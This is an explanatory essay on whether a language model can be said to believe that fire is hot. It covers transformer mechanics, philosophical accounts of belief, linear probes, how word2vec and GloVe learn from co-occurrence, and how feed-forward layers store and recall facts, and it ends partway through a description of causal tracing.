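# What it means for a language model to believe that fire is hot

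## What a belief is and what a language model's weights are

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. If a user asks one of these chatbots what fire feels like, the answer will be "hot". Its replies will also warn against lifting a burning log with bare hands, and they will usually contradict a user who insists that flames are cold. From a person, such replies would be ordinary evidence of a belief that fire is hot.

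It is less clear what to conclude about the model, because nobody wrote the answer into it. The code multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, and none of its lines mentions fire. Training produced these billions of numbers, and no single one of them means "fire is hot". Yet the answer must come from them and the user's question, because the program contains no other source for it.

### From "fire is" to "hot"

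Before the model processes text, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a number. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer cuts into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with 359, 71 and 66291.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a five-token prompt after which "Berlin" should get the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" an even smaller one. Many tokens could plausibly follow "Fire is", including "a" and "the", but few besides "hot" could plausibly follow "The child cried because the fire was very". To write a whole answer, the program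 picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

A language model's weights, also called parameters, are numbers that are set during training and stay the same whatever the user types. When the model processes an input, it uses its weights to compute other numbers, called activations, which vary with the input.

The computation starts with a lookup. Each token number picks out a word vector, a list of numbers that stands for the token inside the model, and these vectors are themselves weights. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. This design is the transformer, and each block has two main parts:

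- An attention layer lets each position in the text draw on other positions. Keller and Eisenmann's example is "bat", whose vector may at first carry features of both the animal and the sport, and may lose the animal ones if "baseball" appears earlier. In "Fire is", attention is the only route by which anything about fire can reach the position of "is", where the model has to predict the next token.
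- A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, with no view of the others.

Both parts add their results to the vector already at that position. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares the directions in this running total to sliders that successive layers move up or down to register that a property is present.

After the last block, the model multiplies the final vector by one more table of weights and gets a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives typical vocabulary sizes of 30,000 to more than 100,000 tokens. A function called softmax turns the scores $u_i$ into probabilities:

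$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the top scores. If "hot" scores 3 points higher than "cold", it is about twenty times as probable when $\tau = 1$, but only about four and a half times as probable when $\tau = 2$.

Training sets the weights that produce these scores. The training program feeds in text from a very large collection, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) notes that the error is a sum over all positions in a passage, so every token tests the model's prediction from the tokens before it. The adjustments change the word vectors as well as all the blocks. Nothing in this objective marks a sentence as true or false, so a line from a fairy tale counts in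 the same way as a line from a physics textbook. Developers then train the model further on examples of instruction-following and on human ratings of its answers, which changes the same weights again.

No single weight in a real model means "fire is hot", but one could in an idealised network. A feature is a direction or pattern in a network's activations that stands for one recognisable property. Beckmann describes an idealised network in which one weight connects a feature for Michael Jordan to a feature for being a basketball player, so that weight alone would hold the fact. Real models represent far more features than they have neurons, so features share neurons, and a link between two features runs through many weights that also serve other links.

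### Belief and its neighbours

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). The word doesn't imply doubt or deep reflection. Most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk.

A belief is an attitude toward a proposition, which is the true or false content of a declarative sentence. "Fire is hot" and "Feuer ist heiß" express the same proposition in two languages. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Galileo, who would have said "La terra si muove" but shared his belief with every English speaker who thinks that the earth moves. So if a model believes that fire is hot, and hasn't just learned to repeat one English phrase, it ought to show that belief in German too.

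People can take different attitudes to the same proposition. One person hopes that the fire is hot, and another doubts it. A belief, unlike a desire, is mistaken if it doesn't match the world. If the fire turns out to be cold, someone who believed it was hot was wrong, while someone who wanted it to be hot was only unlucky. So a list of the concepts active in a system does not reveal what the system believes. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in "kill humans" and in "don't kill humans". Likewise, "fire" and "hot" are both active in someone who denies that fire is hot.

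An association is a link between two items such that one tends to bring up the other, as "salt" brings up "pepper". Unlike a belief, it is neither true nor false. "Hot" reliably brings up "cold", but nobody concludes that hot things are cold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, a single good reason can change a belief, but telling someone that salt has nothing to do with pepper, or offering them $50,000 to stop linking the two, does not break the association. On the traditional account, only new experience does that, such as repeatedly encountering one item without the other.

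Psychologists have used this difference to test whether people's automatic likes and dislikes are associations, as many psychologists had assumed. In one series of experiments, participants read about a man who broke into a building and seemed to ransack it, and their automatic reaction to him was negative. When they learned that he had gone in to rescue people from a fire, the reaction turned positive at once, whereas a mere association should have worn off slowly.

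Learning from word statistics does not imply that a program contains only associations. A child whose father always cooks when he comes home could learn either an association between "daddy" and "dinner" or the conditional belief that if daddy is home, dinner will come soon. The network's construction does not settle the matter either, since a network of weighted connections can in principle carry out rule-governed reasoning over propositions. Experiments are needed to find out what a given model has learned.

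Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as belief that is both true and justified. Edmund Gettier attacked this definition in 1963, and most later accounts amend it but still treat knowledge as a kind of belief, though some philosophers dispute that. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely, and often call whatever a model has stored its "knowledge" or "facts". Beckmann prefers "feature recall" to the usual "factual recall", partly because the connections a model forms in training can be wrong, and the model retrieves them by the same mechanism as correct ones.

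An assertion is the act of claiming that something is so. It differs from a belief because people can lie, and they can leave many of their beliefs unstated. Someone can also utter a sentence without asserting it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, a person who says "if it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" has not claimed that it is raining. Similarly, an actor who says on stage that he is in the biology department is not inviting the audience to believe that he is. Language models often write lines for characters too. If a user asks for a story about a witch who bathes in cold flames, the model will write that fire is cold, but that sentence is poor evidence of what the model holds to be true about fire.

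Next-token probabilities call for the same caution. A probability of 0.9 for "hot" is how likely the model takes "hot" to be the next word in the text, whereas a degree of belief, or credence, is how likely it takes fire to be hot. The two may be close in a physics textbook, but they differ in the witch's story.

### Stored and active belief

A sleeping person still believes that fire is hot. The belief is stored, and it becomes active when she wakes, smells smoke and thinks about what to do. Philosophers call a stored belief "dispositional" and an active one "occurrent". Chalmers applies this distinction to neural networks, suggesting that active attitudes would lie in a network's activations and stored ones in its weights. Beckmann proposes the same mapping but leaves its careful exploration to later work.

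If language models have stored beliefs, these would probably lie largely in the weights and partly elsewhere. Weights persist while the model is idle, whereas activations appear only when an input arrives. But information can also be stored in the text of the conversation, which the model continues to receive as input. If a user mentions early in a conversation that her stove is broken, the model can use this ten replies later without any change to its weights.

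Philosophers asked whether people store each belief separately before anyone asked this about language models. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and it is hard to accept that the mind keeps a separate record of each. One common reply is that a person implicitly believes whatever she can quickly derive from what she has stored. This reply does not cover a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early, although none of its rules states or quickly implies that it should. The pattern comes from many other features of the program working together. Few philosophers would say that the program believes it should bring its queen out, but the example shows that a steady, belief-like pattern need not be stored as a separate entry. Likewise, there may be no place in a language model's weights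 where "fire is hot" is written.

### What the belief does

Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a belief, but they largely agree on what beliefs usually do. The table lists five things that the belief that fire is hot does in a person, each with a test that a researcher could run on a model.

| Job | In a person | A test in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions | She says "hot", however the question is worded | Ask in many wordings and several languages |
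| Supports inferences | She concludes that a pan left over the flame will burn her hand | Set problems that need the fact and never state it |
| Guides action | She puts on an oven glove | Give the model a task that goes wrong if it treats fire as cold |
| Resists denial | A stranger's flat contradiction does not move her | Contradict the model and offer no reasons |
| Yields to evidence | She would make an exception for a strange flame that left a thermometer unmoved | Supply good evidence of an exception and ask again |

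A model that believes fire is hot should keep that answer when someone merely denies it, but revise it when given good evidence. A useful test therefore has to vary the quality of the reasons while keeping the pressure on the model the same. A model that gives way to every contradiction fails such a test, and so does one that never changes its answer.

Action is harder to test than the table suggests, because people with the same belief act differently when they want different things. Two people can both believe that fire is hot, yet one moves a letter towards a flame to destroy it and the other moves it away to keep it. In a definition quoted by *AI Wellbeing* (2025), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker accounts for this by treating belief as a disposition to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief, along with one's other beliefs, were true. To infer a model's belief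 from its choices, a researcher therefore has to know or set its goal. Stating the goal in the instructions helps only if the model follows them.

It makes sense to test each of these jobs separately, because even in people they do not always go together. Patients with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, yet they may go on living with that person and make little effort to find the one they say is missing. Philosophers still disagree about whether to call the delusion a belief. Similarly, a model's good score on direct questions does not establish that it does the other four jobs in the table. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test one connection between such jobs. They infer a single degree of belief from some of a model's outputs and check whether it predicts how the model responds to new prompts.

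### Reading a model from the inside

All five tests examine a model's behavior from the outside. Interpretability research tries to explain what AI systems do in terms that people can understand, and much of it studies the weights and activations inside the model. Unlike people who study brains, these researchers can record every number in the computation, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean. Keller and Eisenmann point out that the purpose of individual parameters remains unclear even though the sequence of matrix multiplications is fully known.

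One of the simplest instruments for the job is the linear probe, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016. A linear probe is a small classifier that learns to read one property from a model's activations. To build one for "this sentence is grammatical", say, a researcher runs many grammatical and ungrammatical sentences through the model and records the activations $h$ at the last token of each. The probe then learns a list of numbers $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

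$$p(\text{grammatical}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out near 1 for the grammatical sentences and near 0 for the others. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a probe of this form. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model's own weights do not change while the probe learns, and the researcher scores the probe on sentences that it has not seen.

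Researchers can use probes to detect information about an agent's situation as well as about grammar. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes probes for an agent that moves around a grid containing a key and a door. Just before the agent acts, linear probes estimate from its activations whether it has the key and what state the door is in, and a more complex classifier estimates its position. No task state appears in both the training and the test data, so a probe cannot score well by memorising particular states.

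A probe's prediction from a model's activations and the model's own answer are separate measurements. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment that injects one of nine sentences into a model's activations, then records both a probe's prediction of which sentence it was and the model's answer. The activations can contain information that does not appear in the answer.

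Information can also be present in a model's activations without affecting what the model does. Activations contain thousands of numbers, and a classifier may find a pattern among them that correlates with a property by accident, or one that later layers ignore. Chalmers cites the objection that such correlations are easy to find. Researchers usually address this by altering the activations along the direction the classifier found and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. If it does, that is stronger evidence that the model uses the information.

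## How word co-occurrence becomes vectors

A transformer's computation starts from word vectors, which it learns in training along with its other weights. Older, simpler programs learn only word vectors, and they learn them only from which words appear near each other. Researchers can derive mathematically, at least to a good approximation, what such a program will learn from a given text, which nobody can yet do for a large language model. The simple programs are therefore a good place to see how close the vectors for "fire" and "hot" can become through counting alone.

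Methods that turn word co-occurrence into vectors rely on the distributional hypothesis that words that appear in similar contexts have similar meanings. The linguist Zellig Harris put this idea forward in 1954.

### Counting neighbours

A program counts co-occurrences by sliding a window along a text, say five words to each side of the current word, and recording every neighbour inside it. The count ignores word order, so "The fire was very hot" and "Hot as it was, the fire went out" each add one to the count for "fire" and "hot".

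Raw counts favour common words. "The" appears near "fire" far more often than "hot" does, but it appears near everything else too. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Here $P(i,j)$ is the share of all recorded pairs that consist of words $i$ and $j$, and $P(i)$ and $P(j)$ are the shares that contain each word. PMI is zero when the two words occur together exactly as often as they would by chance, positive when they occur together more often, and negative when they do so less often.

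Suppose a tiny text yields 100 pairs, each joining "fire" or "ice" to "hot" or "cold". "Fire" and "hot" each appear in 50 of them, so we would expect 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 pairs of "fire" with "hot" by chance. The text has 40, and the natural logarithm of 40/25 is 0.47.

| Pair | Count | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| fire, hot | 40 | 25 | 0.47 |
| fire, cold | 10 | 25 | −0.92 |
| ice, hot | 10 | 25 | −0.92 |
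| ice, cold | 40 | 25 | 0.47 |

### word2vec and GloVe

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec in 2013. It never builds a table like this one. It gives every word two vectors, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour, and fills them with random numbers. Then it goes through the text and repeats four steps:

1. Take a pair from the text, such as "fire" and its neighbour "hot", and compute the dot product of their vectors, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.
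2. Squeeze the dot product into a number between 0 and 1, and treat it as the probability that the pair came from the text.
3. Adjust both vectors slightly so that this probability rises.
4. Draw $k$ random words according to their frequency, pair each of them with "fire", and adjust the vectors so that the probability falls for these made-up pairs.

Over many passes, the upward and downward adjustments come into balance. In the tiny text with $k = 1$, each pass pushes the fire–hot probability up 40 times and down about 25 times, because a random draw sometimes produces "hot" too. The adjustments balance at a probability of 40/65, or 0.62. The dot product that gives this probability is log(40/25) = 0.47, which is the PMI from the table.

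The match is no accident. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, derived the general rule for a word vector $w$ and a neighbour vector $c$:

$$w \cdot c = \text{PMI}(w,c) - \log k$$

The number of random draws only lowers every cell of the table by the same amount. So word2vec in effect looks for two sets of vectors whose dot products reproduce the whole PMI table. Mathematicians call this factorising a matrix.

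GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning published in 2014, first counts how often words occur together and then fits vectors to those counts. It adjusts the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, comes close to the logarithm of the pair's count. Common pairs have more influence on the fit than rare ones, up to a ceiling, and pairs that never occur together have none. The constants can account for how common each word is, which leaves the dot product close to the pair's PMI.

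GloVe starts from ratios between how often a word appears near one word and how often it appears near another. In the tiny text, "hot" makes up 80% of the neighbours of "fire" and 20% of the neighbours of "ice", a ratio of 4. For a word like "the", the ratio would be near 1, so "the" does little to distinguish fire from ice. The logarithm of 4 is 1.39, which is also the difference between the PMI of "fire" with "hot" and that of "ice" with "hot". Subtracting the vector for "ice" from the vector for "fire" therefore shows which words distinguish the two.

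### What fits into a short vector

Levy and Goldberg's rule is exact only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce every cell of the table. In practice they are much too short, so they lose most of the table's detail. In Levy and Goldberg's experiments on English Wikipedia, the vocabulary had 189,533 terms and the vectors had between 100 and 1,000 numbers.

Breaking the table into modes helps show what can stay. Each mode has a weight for every row, a weight for every column, and an overall strength called its singular value. A mode's contribution to a cell is its strength multiplied by the weights for that cell's row and column. Adding up the contributions of all the modes gives the original table.

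The fire and ice table has two modes. The stronger has a singular value of 1.39 and gives "fire" and "hot" a weight of 0.71 and "ice" and "cold" a weight of −0.71. It adds 0.69 to the matching pairs and subtracts 0.69 from the others. The weaker mode, with a singular value of 0.45, subtracts 0.22 from every cell. If each word could have only one number, the best choice would be 0.83 for "fire" and "hot" and −0.83 for "ice" and "cold". This would group fire with hot and ice with cold, and would lose only the constant 0.22 subtracted from every cell.

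It is harder to say which modes word2vec keeps. Vectors built from the best overall approximation of the PMI table do worse than word2vec's on analogies. Pairs that never occur have a PMI of minus infinity, and an approximation that treats all cells alike gives too much weight to very rare pairs. Levy and Goldberg replaced all negative values with zero, arguing that people easily think of words that go with "Canada" ("snow") but hardly ever of words that don't ("desert"). An exact factorisation of that table matched word2vec on word similarity but still did worse on analogies.

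Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved the problem for a close approximation of word2vec. Their program fits its vectors to a normalised co-occurrence table:

$$M^{\star}_{ij} = \frac{P(i,j) - P(i)P(j)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)\right)}$$

For the tiny text this gives 0.46 for "fire" with "hot" and −0.86 for "fire" with "cold", close to the PMI values. But it never drops below −2, even for words that never meet. The program learns the strongest eigenmodes of this table, which are modes that give a word the same weight as a row and as a column. It learns them one at a time, strongest first, until the vectors have no dimensions left. A mode of strength $\lambda$ that starts at a tiny size $s^2$ takes a time of about

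$$\tau = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\lambda}{s^2}$$

to emerge, so a mode that is twice as strong appears in roughly half the time. When the researchers trained on Wikipedia, each of the top modes corresponded to a recognisable topic.

This result applies to a simplified program that uses one vector per word instead of two, replaces word2vec's training formula with an approximation that is accurate for small vectors, and weights word pairs in a particular way. For random starting values, Karkada and colleagues expect, but have not shown, that their derivation is fully rigorous. Their experiments largely compensate for these limitations. On two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the simplified program and ordinary word2vec learned similar features in a similar order and scored about the same on standard tests.

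### Why king − man + woman gives queen

Word vectors are best known for completing analogies. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest word in the vocabulary is often "queen". Training contains no analogies, so this ability must come from the co-occurrence counts.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain it with a model in which every word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not, male or female. Each attribute affects a word's company independently of the others. In the simplest version,

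$$\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)P(j)} = \prod_k (1 \pm s_k)$$

with a plus sign where the two words agree on attribute $k$ and a minus sign where they differ. The number $s_k$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the attribute matters. The fire and ice table is a case of this model with a single attribute, temperature, and $s = 0.6$: agreeing words meet 1.6 times as often as chance predicts, and disagreeing words 0.4 times as often.

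Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each attribute adds its own term to the PMI, whatever the other attributes are. Apart from a part that all words share, each word vector is therefore also a sum, with one component per attribute. If $r$ stands for royal and $m$ for male, then king is $r + m$, man is $-r + m$ and woman is $-r - m$. King minus man plus woman is $r - m$, which is queen.

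In this model, the ratio of another word's frequency near "king" to its frequency near "queen" must equal the ratio for "man" and "woman". If "beard" is one and a half times as common near "king" as near "queen", it must also be one and a half times as common near "man" as near "woman". "Beard" can still be rarer near "king" and "queen" than near "man" and "woman", as long as the ratios match.

Real text follows such rules only approximately, so the researchers tested how far text can depart from them before the analogies fail. In an artificial language with twelve attributes, they deleted 85% of the words and added noise to the remaining counts, and the vectors still completed analogies very well. They also built vectors from Wikipedia and tested them on a standard set of 19,544 analogies, which range from plurals (hand is to hands as rat is to rats) to countries and nationalities. Vectors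 built from the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio did better than those built from the ratio itself. The model predicts this, because without the logarithm some modes mix several attributes.

#### Removing the pairs

The program seems able to learn the relation between king and queen without sentences that mention both. In a 2020 experiment cited by Korchinski and colleagues, Hsiao-Yu Chiang, Jose Camacho-Collados and Zachary Pardos removed the sentences containing both members of such pairs, including king with queen, man with woman and actor with actress. Vectors trained on the remaining text still completed the analogies.

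Korchinski and colleagues ran a version of this test on the Wikipedia table. For each family of analogies, they set the co-occurrence values of its word pairs to zero and built new vectors. Accuracy on the analogies hardly fell, even when they removed the pairs of all the families at once. The analogies did eventually fail in very long vectors, because these include the weak, noisy modes that the deletions create.

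The attribute model explains why so little is lost. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words and 65,536 cells in the table. Each word differs only in gender from one other word, so removing all these pairs changes 256 cells, or one in 256. But the male–female mode depends on every cell. "King" differs from "queen" in how often it appears near "he", "beard", "wife" and hundreds of other words, and removing the pairs doesn't change those counts.

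So the relation between king and queen is spread across the text, and the program can learn it even if no sentence states it. The same reasoning suggests that "fire" would stay close to "hot" even if someone deleted every passage containing both words, because "burn", "smoke" and "oven" would still appear near each of them. None of these experiments tested fire, but if the same holds for it, someone trying to trace a model's answer to its source by searching the training data for "fire is hot" could miss most of the text that produced the answer.

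### Circles, maps and family trees

Many properties are matters of degree or position and do not fit a list of yes-or-no attributes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to months, years and places. It starts from the observation that how often two months occur together in Wikipedia depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. For example, "January" appears with "February" about as often as "June" appears with "July".

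A table with this symmetry has modes shaped like waves. The strongest two are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle a year, so month number $t$ gets the coordinates $\cos(2\pi t/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi t/12)$, and the twelve months form a circle in calendar order. Weaker modes complete two or more cycles a year and add ripples to the circle. Years do not wrap around, so the same theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them. Vectors trained on Wikipedia form such a curve. It has small kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years.

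Here too the researchers removed the direct evidence, by replacing every month–month value in the table with the value expected by chance. They then built vectors of 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and dot products between the new vectors came close to the deleted month–month values. The information survives because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

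"Is a" relations, such as an owl being a bird and a bird being an animal, also affect co-occurrence. WordNet, a database of English, arranges nouns in hierarchies of these relations. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words closer together in the hierarchy co-occur more often on average. For example, "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism". They prove that in an idealised hierarchy of this kind, the modes sort words from coarse to fine. The first mode reflects only how general a word is, the next separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

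To test this, Nava and Wyart sampled thousands of fifteen-word hierarchies from WordNet and compared the modes of the word2vec vectors with the predicted modes. The match was much closer than in a baseline with shuffled words, and it held for many topics.

### From word vectors to a large model

A large language model uses far more information than a table of word pairs contains. It reads words in order, and its activations for a word change with the sentence around it. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) presents a theoretical analysis of simplified versions of next-token training and concludes that concepts also emerge there as the strongest components of the training data's statistics.

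The two 2026 studies looked for the predicted shapes in language models. Karkada and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion weights. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the activations at the last token. The months formed a circle and the years a curve, much as in the word vectors. For the 48 contiguous US states, the strongest patterns changed gradually across the map, as the theory predicts if neighbouring states share more contexts than distant ones.

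The results also contained patterns unrelated to meaning, so even a strong pattern in a model's activations may not represent a concept. Gemma reads numbers digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations. The strongest mode for the states mostly separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest, and the researchers left it out of their comparison.

The word2vec vector for "May" is out of place among the months because word2vec has a single vector for the month and the verb in "you may go". In Gemma, a prompt with enough context to make the meaning clear corrects this, and the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer. The co-occurrence theory does not explain how the layers do this.

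Nava and Wyart examined the weights of the original Gemma 2B instead of its activations. In the final table, which turns the last vector into a score for each token, they found the same coarse-to-fine splits as in word2vec. Kiho Park and colleagues had earlier reported that, in such a model, the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "animal" is nearly at right angles to the vector for "animal". They explained this by its usefulness, since the model can then change the kind of animal without changing whether something is an animal. But vectors that Nava and Wyart derived from co-occurrence alone show nearly the same pattern. The pattern therefore does not prove that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies, though the model may still use it.

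These tests make it likely that simple co-occurrence shapes much of the layout of concepts inside large models. Other studies that Karkada and colleagues cite support this, having found that language models learn simple correlations between tokens before complex ones. But the removal experiments changed only the tables behind word vectors, and neither team retrained Gemma on altered text to see whether its circle would remain. The models have the shape the theory predicts, but this is weaker evidence than changing the co-occurrences in the training text and seeing the shape change. Both models are also small, and Nava and Wyart left words with several meanings out of their test.

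### Nearness is not a claim

In the tiny text, "hot" and "cold" were at opposite ends of the only axis. In vectors trained on real text they are close together, because people use both words to describe water, weather, drinks and hands. Suppose the PMI of "hot" and "cold" with "fire" and "ice" stays as in the table, but we add eight words, such as "water", that each have a PMI of 1 with both. The cosine similarity of their rows, which is 1 for rows that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, then rises from −0.81 to 0.79. The rows still differ along the axis that separates hot from cold, but the shared contexts now have a larger effect on the similarity.

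The closeness of the vectors for "fire" and "hot" accurately reflects how people use the words. But it is only an association, like the closeness of "king" and "queen", so it is neither true nor false.

One objection is that the vectors contain more than nearness, because "fire" lies at the hot end of an axis from cold to hot, and this could be read as a record that fire is hot. The position could also be read as a record of which words occur near "fire", and the word "blanket" shows how the two readings differ. "Blanket" probably occurs often near "cold", "winter" and "shiver", and may well lie towards the cold end. Its vector would be mistaken if the axis recorded the temperatures of things, but correct if it recorded co-occurrence. Nothing in word2vec's training or use favours the temperature reading over the co-occurrence one, so there is no good reason to call the vector an error, and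 there is no belief without the possibility of error.

Word vectors also respond to evidence the way associations do. Adding the sentence "this fire is cold" to the tiny text raises the count for "fire" with "cold" from 10 to 11 and the PMI from −0.92 to −0.85. The change would be the same whether the sentence came from a careful experiment, a fairy tale or a typing error.

A table of pairs leaves out several things a system would need to get from relatedness to "fire is hot". The system would have to apply "hot" to "fire", which takes more than linking the two words, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" produce the same pairs. It would have to distinguish relations, because "fire" also occurs with "smoke", "brigade" and "water", and fire is none of these. It would also have to register negation, because all ten pairs of "fire" with "cold" in the tiny text could come from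 sentences that say fire is *not* cold, and the table would look the same.

Transformers can meet these requirements, at least in principle, because their attention layers can use word order and words like "not", and their other layers can store what follows from a particular subject. But a system that can form the proposition that fire is hot can also form the proposition that fire is cold, and must do so to write the witch's story. To have a belief about this, it would also have to treat one of the two as true.

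## How a fact is stored in weights and recalled

Word vectors can place "fire" near "hot", but they cannot apply one word to the other. In a transformer, the attention and feed-forward layers do that, and researchers have worked out much of how they do it for simple facts in fairly small models. Most of this research splits a fact into a subject, a relation and an attribute. A typical prompt is "Beats Music is owned by". The subject is "Beats Music", "is owned by" expresses the relation, and the model should supply the attribute, "Apple". In "Fire is hot", the subject is "fire" and the attribute is "hot".

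### Three steps from "fire" to "hot"

The standard account of recall comes largely from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights, on about 1,200 prompts each that the model completed correctly. Applied to "Fire is", their account has three steps:

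1. At the position of "fire", the early feed-forward layers add attributes of the subject to the vector. For fire these might include "hot", "smoke" and "burning".
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the last position. In "Fire is" the relation word already stands there, but in "The temperature of fire is" the word "temperature" has some way to travel.
3. In later layers, attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, use the information at the last position to pick out the fitting attribute from the vector at "fire". They copy it across, and "hot" gets a high score.

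Attention in these models uses only the current and earlier positions, so nothing at the position of "fire" can depend on the words that follow. The enriched vector there is therefore the same in "Fire is", "Fire produces" and "Fire needs".

Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to chosen words in a few neighbouring layers at a time to find out when information reaches it. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last position before the attribute does.

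They also examined the subject's vector at intermediate layers by multiplying it by the model's final table of weights, as the model does after its last layer, and taking the 50 top-scoring words. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "armor". In the later layers, nearly half of the top words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. When they used the average of the subject's original word vectors instead, the share was 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. They then switched off different layers and found that the early feed-forward layers were the main source of the added words.

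This measure counts related words, whether or not they are true of the subject. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contains "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". So enrichment alone does not give the model anything like a belief about Sukarno's country. Later steps have to select the right word from this mixture.

The account is also incomplete for the models it came from. Geva and colleagues found that attention heads extracted the attribute in about 70% of predictions. The weights of these heads often encoded links between subjects and attributes, which suggests that attention stores some facts as well as moving them.

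### The feed-forward layer as a memory

If early feed-forward layers supply "hot", they need some way to connect it with "fire". Leaving out small constants, a feed-forward layer computes

$$\text{FF}(x) = \varphi(xW_K)\,W_V$$

where $x$ is the vector at one position. Each column of the table $W_K$ is a key, and the matching row of $W_V$ is its value. The layer takes the dot product of $x$ with every key, which measures how well they match. The function $\varphi$ removes or shrinks negative matches. The layer then multiplies each value by the strength of its match and adds up the results.

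Suppose a tiny layer has two keys. In each vector, the first number stands for fire, the second stands for ice, and increasing the third raises the score of "hot". The vector for "fire" is $x = (2, 0, 0)$, and $\varphi$ replaces negative numbers with zero.

| | Key | Match with "fire" | After $\varphi$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 0, 1.5) |
| Cell 2 | (−1, 1, 0) | −2 | 0 | (0, 0, −1.5) |

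The output is 2 × (0, 0, 1.5) = (0, 0, 3). The model adds this to the original vector and gets (2, 0, 3). If the final table scores "hot" by the third number and gives "cold" a score of 0, "hot" is 3 points ahead. For "ice", with the vector (0, 2, 0), the other cell responds, and "cold" is 3 points ahead.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed this reading of the layer. It conjectured that each key responds to certain patterns in the input, and that the matching value represents which tokens tend to follow those patterns. According to *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey by Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), experiments did link keys to text patterns that people can recognise. Later work found that values often encode recognisable concepts.

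Many newer models use a gated version of the layer, which multiplies each match by another number computed from $x$. This number can be negative, so the same cell can raise the score of "hot" for one input and lower it for another. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) found in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* that the key-value interpretation still works for these layers, and that people can find meaningful concepts among their cells.

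In one of their tests, classifiers that read properties such as sentiment from a layer's activations scored 0.83 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.80 on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. The formula guarantees that every feed-forward layer, even an untrained one, matches keys and adds up values, but not that any one cell contains a fact.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find where in the computation a fact comes in. The experiment runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

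1. In the clean run, the researcher records all the activations and the probability of the right answer, "Seattle".
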